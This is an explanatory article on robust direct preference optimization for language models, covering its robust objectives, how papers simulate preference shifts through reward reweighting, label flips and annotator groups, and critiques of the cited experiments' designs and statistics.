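# Simulating preference distribution shift to evaluate robust direct preference optimization

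## What is a preference distribution, and which parts of it can shift?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model to give responses that people prefer. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the response an annotator preferred. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

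Those pairs come from particular people, who judged particular prompts at a particular time. The people who later use the model may want other things or ask about other subjects, and some of the original labels may be wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed variants, collectively called robust DPO, that should lose less performance than ordinary DPO when training and test preferences differ or when the labels contain errors. They test these variants by creating artificial mismatches between training and test data. Both the methods and the tests refer to the preference distribution, the joint distribution over prompts, response pairs and labels that generates the data.

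### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from a reference model and ask people which they prefer. The reference model is usually the same language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, so a label is partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, describes that chance with one number per response. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

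$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The chance that a response is labeled as preferred depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the response's reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher.

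Nobody observes the rewards. RLHF estimates them and then looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty (with weight $\beta$) for drifting away from the reference model. That problem has a known solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the margin. For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$,

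$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right], \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m).$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model, treated as a Bradley–Terry model, assigns to the annotator's label.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Before training, the model equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. After some training, the model gives the two responses −36 and −44. The log-ratios are +4 and −6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.31$. Now suppose the label was wrong. With the corrected label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1) \approx 1.31$. The difference between the two losses is 1, and for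 every pair it equals the margin. A reversed label therefore changes the loss most where the model is most confident, and several robust variants work by limiting large margins.

### The robust objective

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over the training pairs, which makes sense if future pairs come from the same distribution. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average with a worst case:

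$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P:\, D(P,P^{o})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $z$ is one example (prompt, two responses, label), $P^{o}$ is the training distribution, and $D$ measures how far another distribution $P$ is from $P^{o}$. The ambiguity set contains all distributions within radius $\rho$ of $P^{o}$. When the radius is zero, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

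Versions of robust DPO differ mainly in $D$. Xu and colleagues' KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. Their WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one, given a chosen measure of distance between examples. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move, however far it goes.

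The KL divergence is infinite if $P$ gives weight to any example that has probability zero in the data, so a KL set around a finite dataset contains only reweightings of the pairs already there. KLDPO therefore gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. A Wasserstein set also contains uncollected examples that are close to collected ones under the chosen measure of distance. Two methods with the same radius can therefore protect against quite different shifts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from 2026, treats the whole ambiguity set, not just its radius, as the definition of the shift a method protects against.

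The effect on a single pair is easiest to see when only the label is uncertain, as in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which lets each label flip with a probability of up to $\rho$. When the margin is positive, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times the margin. With $\rho = 0.1$, the pair above has a robust loss of $0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41$. The ordinary DPO loss on a pair always falls as the margin grows, but the robust loss is lowest at a finite margin, $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.2 for $\rho = 0.1$. At $\rho = 0.5$ this margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

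Researchers rarely train large models on the exact worst case. WDPO instead penalizes the gradient of the loss, and KLDPO uses an approximate reweighting formula. Experiments therefore test these approximations, and the theoretical guarantee applies only to the extent that they are accurate.

### Why papers simulate shifts

The robust objective involves distributions from which nobody has data. Xu and colleagues note that this makes training difficult, since the training distribution is the only one in the ambiguity set from which they have samples. Testing is just as difficult, because no one can sample in advance from the distribution the model will meet after release. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, lists differences among annotators, selection bias and drift over time as reasons why that distribution may differ from the training one. Mandal and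 colleagues add that the task itself may change.

Researchers take a distribution they control, change it by a known amount, and measure the effect on the model. They can vary the size of the shift, and they know the correct label on every test pair because they wrote the rule that produces it. But they also choose the direction of the shift, and may choose one that suits the method's ambiguity set.

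### The four factors

To change a distribution in a controlled way, one has to say which part of it changes. Jian and Yang give each example a group $g$, which might be a population of users, a region or a type of request, and write the distribution as a product. With $s$ for the label,

$$P(g,x,y_1,y_2,s) = \underbrace{w(g)}_{\text{group}}\cdot \underbrace{P(x\mid g)}_{\text{prompt}}\cdot \underbrace{P(y_1,y_2\mid x,g)}_{\text{response pair}}\cdot \underbrace{P(s\mid x,y_1,y_2,g)}_{\text{label}}.$$

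Summing over the groups gives the preference distribution. Datasets often do not record the group, so a change in group weights can look like a change in individual preferences. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the shorter of two answers. If A supplies 90% of the annotators, 75% of the labels favour the shorter answer. If A makes up only 20% of the later users, the figure is 40%, so the majority preference reverses even though no individual's preference has changed.

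The four test constructions in the literature act on different factors:

| Construction | Factor it is meant to change | Typical procedure | Side that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted reward objectives | Label | Mix two rewards with one weight for training and another for testing | Test |
| Held-out or reweighted groups | Group | Leave a group out of training, or alter the proportions at test time | Test |
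| Injected label flips | Label | Swap the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs | Training |
| Changed prompts or tasks | Prompt | Reword the prompts, or test on another dataset | Test |

In reward reweighting, the labels come from a combined reward $\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2$, where the mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much each of the two objectives counts. Jian and Yang, for example, mix a score for anger with a score for fear, and set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for training and 0.8 for the shifted test.

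Researchers who inject label flips usually corrupt the training labels and keep the test set clean, so the test still represents what people want. Reweighted rewards, changed groups and changed prompts instead leave the training data intact and alter the test. This difference affects what a method can learn. If the flips are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, the correct preference is still the more common one in the training data, and more data will help to recover it. When the test follows a new labelling rule, the training data may contain no information about that rule, in which case a method can at most avoid committing too strongly to the old one.

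No construction in the table targets the response pairs. Jian and Yang hold the pairs fixed because an offline dataset contains a fixed set of them. Yet deployment always changes the responses, since users read those from the trained model, while the training pairs usually come from the reference model. Public datasets add another mismatch because the model that wrote the responses may not be available. In that case, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fitting a reference model to the preferred responses.

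The constructions also do not always change one factor at a time. Jian and Yang form each training pair from the best and worst of eight sampled responses under the mixed reward. If they select test pairs the same way, a new mixing weight changes the pairs as well as the labels. Mandal and colleagues train on preference data from Unified-Feedback and test on HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. They focus on changes in prompts, but a new dataset probably also differs in its responses and standard of judgement.

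Researchers disagree about which factors to protect against shift. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that an ambiguity set over the whole joint distribution is too cautious, because the worst case can put weight on prompts and responses that will hardly ever occur. They protect only against shifts in the label factor. They reason that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, whereas annotators stay inconsistent however many labels developers gather. This seems right for collecting training data but is less convincing for deployment, where users choose the prompts and a larger sample of the old prompts gives no information about the new ones. Jian and Yang instead give groups, prompts and labels separate radii.

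Separate radii at least make it possible to compare the shift in a test directly with the shift a method allows for. Jian and Yang's group test moves six groups from proportions of 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% to equal shares. This is a shift of about 0.32 in total variation distance, the measure they use for group shift. The largest group radius in their search was 0.2, so the test distribution lies outside the ambiguity set of every model they could have selected. A model could still score well on this test, but the worst-case objective does not guarantee it.

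### What the tests measure

An in-distribution test uses fresh data drawn in the same way as the training data. A shifted test uses data whose prompts, groups or labelling rule differ from those of training. Papers need both tests, because a method may score higher on the shifted test simply by being better everywhere. A separate quantity, the robustness gain, accounts for this. When the training data is corrupted with injected label flips, the clean test is the shifted one, and a test with the same flips would be the in-distribution one.

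Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model ranks the preferred response above the other. For a DPO model, the natural way to rank a pair is by the sign of the margin, so the pair in the worked example, with a margin of 1, counts as correct, as it would with a margin of 0.01. Many papers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Both metrics use existing responses, so they take little compute but provide little information about the responses the model generates.

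Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a competing response. The judge can be a person, a reward model, or a language model (an LLM judge), and the competing response can come from another model or from the dataset. Kim and colleagues compare each generated response with the dataset's preferred response, once with a reward model as judge and once with GPT-4o-mini, which receives the two responses in random order. Their win rates cannot be compared with win rates against another trained model.

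The label-change rate is the share of response pairs whose preferred response differs between the training rule and the test rule. It describes the test, while the other measures describe the model. For example, Jian and Yang use two mixing weights, 0.2 and 0.8, for alpha, which here is the weight on anger, with the rest on fear. If response A scores 0.2 for anger and 0.7 for fear, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.4, A wins by 0.60 to 0.44 at an alpha of 0.2. At 0.8, B wins by 0.56 to 0.30, so the label changes. If A scored higher on both emotions, it would win at every mixing weight. If every pair were like that, even a large change in alpha would give a label-change rate of zero, and the shifted test would have the same labels as the in-distribution test.

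## What does reweighting the reward objectives test?

In a reward-reweighting test, a reward model replaces the annotators, and researchers shift the preferences by changing the mixing weight alpha between training and testing. Xu and colleagues use this design in two experiments on WDPO and KLDPO. In the first, a small model writes texts that express emotions. In the second, a larger model answers users' questions and a reward model called ArmoRM scores the answers. A third experiment, on public benchmarks, changes the prompts and tasks instead. Their paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) has since reused the first two experiments.

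### The Emotion test

The Emotion dataset contains short texts, each labeled with one of six emotions. Xu and colleagues drop the rarest emotion, surprise, and join up to three random texts into one that keeps all their labels, so that the reward model learns from texts with several emotions. The reward model is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. Its accuracy on test data is 84%.

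Another copy of GPT-2 learns to write texts like those in the dataset and serves as the reference model. Xu and colleagues give it the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of each text as a prompt and sample two continuations of up to 64 tokens. The reward model scores both continuations for anger and fear, and one of two formulas combines the scores:

$$r_{\text{convex}} = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}, \qquad r_{\text{geometric}} = r_{\text{anger}}^{\,\alpha}\; r_{\text{fear}}^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

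The training labels use an alpha of 0.1, so they mostly favour fearful texts, but the convex and geometric formulas can still rank texts differently. Suppose one text scores 0.01 for anger and 0.9 for fear, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. The convex formula scores the first text higher, by 0.81 to 0.66, while the geometric formula scores the second higher, by 0.64 to 0.57, because a score near zero on either emotion lowers the product. Training on geometric labels therefore gives a model some incentive to include anger even when anger's weight is only 0.1.

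Xu and colleagues train DPO, WDPO and KLDPO on these pairs for 40 epochs (passes through the data). They then score the models' responses with the same formula at other values of alpha, so the results are average rewards, not preference accuracies or win rates. DPO does best when the test alpha is close to 0.1, and its score falls sharply as alpha moves towards 1 and the formula rewards anger. The scores of WDPO and KLDPO stay roughly level and are higher than DPO's under shift.

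For the convex formula, however, a model's average anger and fear scores determine its whole curve. A trained model writes the same responses whatever alpha the researchers later use to score them, so its average score is alpha times its average anger score plus (1 − alpha) times its average fear score, which is a straight line in alpha. Testing more values of alpha adds only sampling noise.

Suppose, as an illustration, that DPO's responses average 0.70 for fear and 0.10 for anger, and that a robust model's responses average 0.55 and 0.30. At an alpha of 0.1, DPO leads by 0.64 to 0.525. At 0.9, the robust model leads by 0.325 to 0.16. Its lead has gone from −0.115 to +0.165, a robustness gain of 0.28. In general,

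$$\text{robustness gain} = (\alpha_{\text{test}}-\alpha_{\text{train}})\times\big[\text{lead in anger} - \text{lead in fear}\big].$$

The gain is positive whenever the robust model scores lower than DPO on fear and at least as high on anger. A model that had trained less than DPO might well do this, since it would write less fearful text and keep about as much anger as the reference model. A level line only means that a model's anger and fear scores are about equal, so a model that scored 0.2 on both would have a level line and poor results everywhere.

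Xu and colleagues present these results only as plots, and they don't report the number of random seeds or the variation between runs in the text or captions. In the same test, Sahu and Wells average over 64 prompts. If we assume that the scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.05, not counting variation from retraining. Noise of this size could explain a small gap between two curves, but not a large one.

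They also do not explain how they chose the radius. For KLDPO, they set it indirectly through a temperature $\tau$, which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss. In their benchmark experiment, $\tau$ ranges from 0.005 to 0.1. If one pair's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large at a $\tau$ of 0.1 and about 500 million times as large at 0.005, so these settings correspond to very different ambiguity sets. If researchers choose whichever setting scores best on the shifted test, they have tuned the method on a distribution that was supposed to be unknown. They could avoid this by choosing the setting at one alpha and reporting results at another.

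### How large is the shift?

The label-change rate is needed to tell how large a shift a change in alpha produces. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells report it, so the following figures are an original calculation.

Take a random pair of responses, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between their scores on the two objectives. Under the convex formula, the sign of $\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha)d_2$ determines which response has the higher reward. Suppose that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are Gaussian with equal variance and correlation $r$. Their means are zero, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The correlation between the mixed differences at a training weight $\alpha$ and a test weight $\alpha'$ is

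$$c = \frac{\alpha\alpha' + (1-\alpha)(1-\alpha') + r\,[\alpha(1-\alpha')+\alpha'(1-\alpha)]}{\sqrt{v(\alpha)\,v(\alpha')}}, \qquad v(\alpha)=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2+2r\alpha(1-\alpha),$$

and the label-change rate is $\arccos(c)/\pi$.

The last step has a geometric explanation. After rescaling, each response pair can be drawn as an arrow in the plane that is equally likely to point in any direction. Each labelling rule splits the plane in half with a straight line and labels each pair by the side its arrow falls on. The two lines cross at an angle whose cosine is $c$. The rules disagree when the arrow falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which cover a fraction $\arccos(c)/\pi$ of all directions.

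| Correlation between the two reward differences | Labels that change when alpha moves from 0.2 to 0.8 | Labels that change when alpha moves from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 51% | 60% |
| 0 | 34% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 12% |

Moving alpha from 0.2 to 0.8 changes about four times as many labels when the objectives are unrelated as when their correlation is 0.9. If one objective's score differences vary three times as much as the other's, the same move changes 27% of the labels at zero correlation instead of 34%, because the more variable objective has more influence on the mix at both weights. The calculation also applies to the geometric formula if one uses the logarithms of the scores.

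Real score differences are not Gaussian, but researchers do not need to assume they are. They have the reward model and the sampled pairs, so they can apply both rules to every pair and count the disagreements before training.

Xu and colleagues write in their main text that they assign labels with the Bradley–Terry model, but in their appendix they describe the chosen and rejected responses as determined by the mixed score, which suggests that the higher score always wins. The difference matters because emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so Bradley–Terry would label even the clearest pair correctly only 73% of the time. In the earlier example, where response A has the higher mixed score at an alpha of 0.2 and the lower one at 0.8, the probability that A wins under Bradley–Terry would fall only from 54% to 44%.

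The labelling method also determines whether KLDPO's ambiguity set can contain the shift. With the random labels in this example, the KL divergence between the test and training distributions is about 0.02, so a small radius is enough. If the response with the higher score always wins, A's probability of winning falls from 100% to zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, so no finite radius would be large enough.

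### The ArmoRM test

The second experiment replaces the two emotions with qualities that people might want in an assistant. The reward model, ArmoRM, comes from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to give each prompt and response 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity. The scores are based on ratings from several datasets, including HelpSteer, rated by people, and UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. A small network then weights the scores according to the prompt and combines them into one overall score.

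Xu and colleagues use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, and sample two responses to each prompt from HelpSteer2, a dataset of user requests. The training labels come from an equal mix of two ArmoRM scores, so alpha is 0.5. They do this for three different pairs of scores and test each trained model on five scores: HelpSteer helpfulness, HelpSteer correctness, HelpSteer coherence, UltraFeedback honesty and the overall ArmoRM score. They report that WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five for every training pair. They describe three of the five as unseen in training, but the number depends on the pair:

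| Scores mixed for the training labels | Test scores also used in training | Unseen test scores |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback truthfulness and HelpSteer complexity | None | 5 |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness and HelpSteer coherence | Coherence | 4 |
| HelpSteer correctness and HelpSteer helpfulness | Correctness, helpfulness | 3 |

Only the correctness–helpfulness pair matches the description, and it is also the only pair whose training objectives are both among the five scores. The robust methods beat DPO on those two objectives as well, so part of their advantage comes from doing better at the original task. Calculating the robustness gain would require subtracting that lead from their lead on the other scores. For the truthfulness–complexity pair, neither training objective is among the five scores, so the robustness gain cannot be calculated from them.

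In an appendix, Xu and colleagues run a version closer to the Emotion test. They again train at an alpha of 0.5, then test at seven values from 0 to 1. For a mix of honesty and complexity, WDPO and KLDPO clearly beat DPO when alpha moves in either direction. Xu and colleagues also report better results for the robust methods on two other mixes, especially for WDPO on the mix of UltraFeedback helpfulness and HelpSteer coherence.

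These scores are again straight lines in alpha, so the gap between two models is too, and its value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0 and 1. A method that beats DPO at both ends must therefore also beat it at 0.5, on the rule that produced the training labels. Any robustness gain towards one objective also comes with an equal loss towards the other. For example, if a method leads DPO by 0.02 at an alpha of 0.5 and by 0.05 at 1, it must trail by 0.01 at 0. This test can show that one method is better than another, but no method can achieve a positive robustness gain in both directions.

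The scale of ArmoRM's scores may cause a further problem. According to measurements in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, ArmoRM's scores for the two responses in a pair typically differ by about 0.02 to 0.10. If researchers put such differences directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, the better response would win only 50.5 to 52.5% of the time, and the labels would be almost pure noise. Wang, Xiong and colleagues avoid this in their own training by multiplying the scores by a factor that starts at 100. Both Xu and colleagues and Sahu and Wells describe the ArmoRM labels as determined by the mixed score, so they probably avoid the problem too, by letting the higher score win. It would help if they said so, since the strength of the training signal depends on how the scores are turned into labels.

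### How new are the unseen objectives?

A test score left out of the training labels can still measure nearly the same thing as one that was included. Human ratings give some idea of how often this happens. Five of ArmoRM's scores come from the *HelpSteer* (2023) ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer set of ratings on the same five attributes, with at least three annotators per response. The paper reports how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in both datasets. The table adds the share of response pairs on which the attribute and helpfulness would disagree, calculated with the Gaussian formula above. For two unrelated attributes, the share would be 50%.

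| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Pairs in disagreement | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Pairs in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 18% | 0.94 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 28% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 42% | 0.18 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 42% | 0.06 | 48% |

Correctness and helpfulness, the two objectives in the only ArmoRM training mix with three unseen scores, are the closest pair in the table. Even a move from pure correctness to pure helpfulness would change only about 11 to 18% of the labels. Complexity would give a much larger shift, but Xu and colleagues use it only for training, not as one of the five test scores.

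These percentages are rough. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and are far from Gaussian, especially for coherence, which averages 3.64 in HelpSteer2. The published correlations are also calculated across responses to different prompts, whereas the label-change rate depends on differences between two responses to the same prompt. The correlations cover only each attribute's relationship with helpfulness, not relationships between other attributes, such as coherence and correctness.

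ArmoRM's scores probably agree with one another more than the human ratings do. All 19 scores are weighted sums of the same vector, the language model's internal state after it reads the last token of the response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the weights. They found that most of the scores are "highly correlated with verbosity", so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others before combining them into the overall score. Xu and colleagues use this corrected overall score, but they take their four individual objectives from the stage before the correction. A model that learns to write longer responses could therefore do better on four of the five test scores through length alone.

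Suppose two scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with verbosity and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would be 0.64, and they would rank 28% of pairs differently, compared with 50% if they were uncorrelated. The 0.8 is an assumption, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not publish the correlations between the 19 scores. Anyone with the model could calculate them from the sampled responses in a few hours.

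Some of the objectives also overlap by definition. Wang, Xiong and colleagues note that HelpSteer correctness is quite similar to UltraFeedback truthfulness, and that both datasets include helpfulness. They keep the scores separate because different judges produced them with different instructions. That is reasonable for training a reward model, but in a robustness test it means that a model can train on truthfulness and then be tested on correctness as an unseen objective. The overall ArmoRM score is a weighted combination of the other scores, so it also includes the training objectives unless their weights are zero.

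The five attributes may also leave out much of what distinguishes one user from another. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) is a benchmark in which people chose the response that best suited a particular user. A reward model rated each response on the HelpSteer2 attributes, and its ratings correlated little with people's choices. The ratings may be inaccurate, but if the finding holds, no reweighting of helpfulness, correctness and coherence would simulate that kind of difference between users, however many labels it changed.

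### One reward model as annotator and judge

In both experiments, the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the trained models' responses, so its mistakes count as correct in both training and evaluation. If the emotion classifier gives high fear scores to texts that repeat a certain phrase, DPO trains the model to use that phrase, and the model then scores higher in the evaluation for using it. People would not find these texts frightening, but the evaluation includes no human ratings.

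Testing on another objective only partly solves this problem. The anger and fear scores come from the same classifier, and ArmoRM's scores all come from the same internal state. An unusual text could raise several scores at once, so a method that exploits such texts would seem to generalize to unseen objectives. The experiments cannot distinguish this from a real improvement.

The test can be defended as a simulation in which the reward model defines the truth. Statisticians often check a new method on artificial data because they know the process that produced the data and can tell whether the method recovered it. With a simulated reward, researchers can also score any text that a model writes, not just the pairs in a dataset. The claim under test is that robust training limits the damage when the labelling rule changes, and the rule does not have to match anyone's real preferences to test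 that.

This seems right as long as the conclusion is limited to the simulation. Such a result can support the claim that KLDPO loses less than DPO when one known reward replaces another. It gives much weaker support to Xu and colleagues' motivating claim that preferences differ between regions and populations and change over time. The defence also leaves one assumption untested. When labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, the simulated annotators behave exactly as the DPO loss assumes, but real people may not. Wang, Xiong and colleagues cite work showing that the model cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

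Scoring the responses with a second reward model would help to distinguish better text from text that exploits the first model's errors. For instance, researchers could label the pairs with ArmoRM and score the responses with Skywork-Reward, which is also measured in *reward-lens*. The two models would not be fully independent, because both build on closely related Llama models and may share some errors.

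### Do the results hold up in a second paper?

Sahu and Wells describe their Emotion and ArmoRM experiments as replications of those by Xu and colleagues. They compare DPO, WDPO and KLDPO with REBEL, a method that also learns from pairs but uses the reward itself. In each round, REBEL samples two responses from the current model, takes the difference between their rewards, and adjusts the model so that the relative probabilities of the responses match it. Sahu and Wells add three robust versions, which use the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. (Chi-squared is the average squared relative change in probability.)

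The Emotion test has the same main design, with GPT-2 trained at an alpha of 0.1 and tested at values from 0 to 1 under both mixing formulas. Sahu and Wells again find that DPO scores well at 0.1 and worse as alpha moves away from it. They call the improvement from WDPO and KLDPO "modest", while the robust REBEL versions do better and the chi-squared version is the most stable. They describe DPO's decline as linear, but under the convex formula any model's score is linear in alpha.

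In the ArmoRM test, they average over 128 prompts and list honesty, coherence and the overall score as the unseen objectives. This implies that they trained on correctness and helpfulness, the two most closely related attributes in the HelpSteer data. DPO and plain REBEL do noticeably worse on the unseen scores, WDPO and KLDPO recover some of the drop, and the robust REBEL versions recover more. Like Xu and colleagues, they report the results of both tests only in plots.

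Several details differ from the original experiments:

- Xu and colleagues sample their pairs once, from the reference model. Sahu and Wells sample 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds, from whichever model is in training. DPO thus sees pairs from its own current responses, which removes one mismatch that it normally faces.
- Their emotion labels are definitely random draws from the Bradley–Terry model.
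- Their main text describes the same emotion classifier as Xu and colleagues, but their appendix describes one that learns a single emotion per text. If its scores are probabilities that add up to 1, a text that scores higher for fear has less room for anger. The correlation between the two would then probably be negative, and the same change in alpha would change more labels.
- They say that the ArmoRM objectives have equal weight and also that alpha is 0.1 in training. Both cannot be true.

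The random labels make the comparison between DPO and REBEL hard to interpret. DPO learns from a label that may be right only 54% of the time, while REBEL receives the exact difference in reward for the same pair. REBEL's advantage may come from this better information, which it would have with or without a shift. Comparing WDPO or KLDPO with ordinary DPO avoids this problem because all three use the labels. The two papers agree on the direction of the effect in that comparison, although Sahu and Wells describe it as smaller.

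Sahu and Wells also run a test that evaluates against human judgments instead of the reward model's. They train on HelpSteer2 prompts with labels from ArmoRM and test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. The "win rate" they report is the preference accuracy defined earlier.

| Method | Preference accuracy, 1-billion-parameter model | Preference accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model |
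|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

This is better evidence than the plots, because people supplied the test labels and Sahu and Wells report a margin of error. The margins for DPO, WDPO and KLDPO are between 1.4 and 1.6 points, about what sampling alone would produce with 1,000 test pairs, and their test set has at most 1,024. WDPO leads DPO by 1.3 to 1.4 points and KLDPO leads it by 2.0 to 2.5, so the advantage of robust DPO is about the size of the error. The differences are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because all methods are tested on the same pairs. Plain REBEL, which has no protection against shift, leads DPO by about as much as WDPO and KLDPO do.

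The HH-RLHF test changes the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels all at once, so it no longer isolates the effect of changing the reward weights. Sahu and Wells also don't report accuracy on unseen pairs from the training distribution, so readers cannot calculate a robustness gain. Their appendix raises some doubt about the data. It describes holding out a small part of HH-RLHF for testing and training on the rest, while the main text states that they never train on it.

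## What does holding out or reweighting annotator groups test?

The reward-reweighting tests use one reward model to represent every annotator, while group tests use real or simulated people with different preferences. The term "group shift" covers two kinds of group test that measure different abilities. In a reweighted-group test, every group supplies training data, and researchers either change the groups' proportions at test time or report the worst group's score. This measures how evenly a model serves groups it has learned from. In a held-out-group test, one group appears only in the test data, so the test measures how well the model predicts the preferences of people it has never learned from.

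### A minority of one in ten

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the annotators and group B 10%. Members of each group agree with one another, but the two groups disagree on a fifth of the response pairs. A model with no information about the annotator's group has to rank each of these pairs the same way for everyone. The table gives its preference accuracy, assuming it ranks all other pairs correctly.

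| How the model ranks contested pairs | Group A | Group B | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, equal shares | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always as A does | 100% | 80% | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| By chance | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always as B does | 80% | 100% | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| As the person asking does | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model that always sides with A scores 98% on an in-distribution test, although it is wrong for members of B on one pair in five. Changing the test to equal shares lowers its score to 90%, but the other two models that ignore the group also score 90%, so this test does not distinguish the three. Worst-group accuracy, by contrast, is highest for the model that ranks contested pairs by chance. Compared with the model that always sides with A, it scores 10 points higher for B and 10 points lower for A, which lowers the original average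 by 8 points.

Ordinary DPO produces roughly the first row. On a contested pair, 90% of labels match group A's choice, so the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If the loss on agreed pairs is close to zero, the average loss is about 0.02 for group A and 0.46 for group B. A method that weights both groups equally reduces the margin on contested pairs to zero, and each group's loss becomes 0.14. The worst group's loss falls by 70%, while the average over the original population roughly doubles, from 0.065 to 0.14.

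Only the last row satisfies everyone, and reweighting alone does not produce it. The model also needs an input that identifies the group it is serving, such as a prompt that names it. It can then learn a different ranking for each group, so A's larger size no longer overrides B's preferences. B is still at a disadvantage because it has a ninth as much data as A.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

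Most later work on group shift in DPO builds on or compares itself with Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO), a method that Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, introduced for annotators from different populations. If $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on the pairs from group $g$, GRPO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

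where the weights $w_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. The ambiguity set therefore contains every mixture of the training groups and has no radius. Jian and Yang's test with equal group shares lies outside the ambiguity sets in their own search, but it would lie inside this one.

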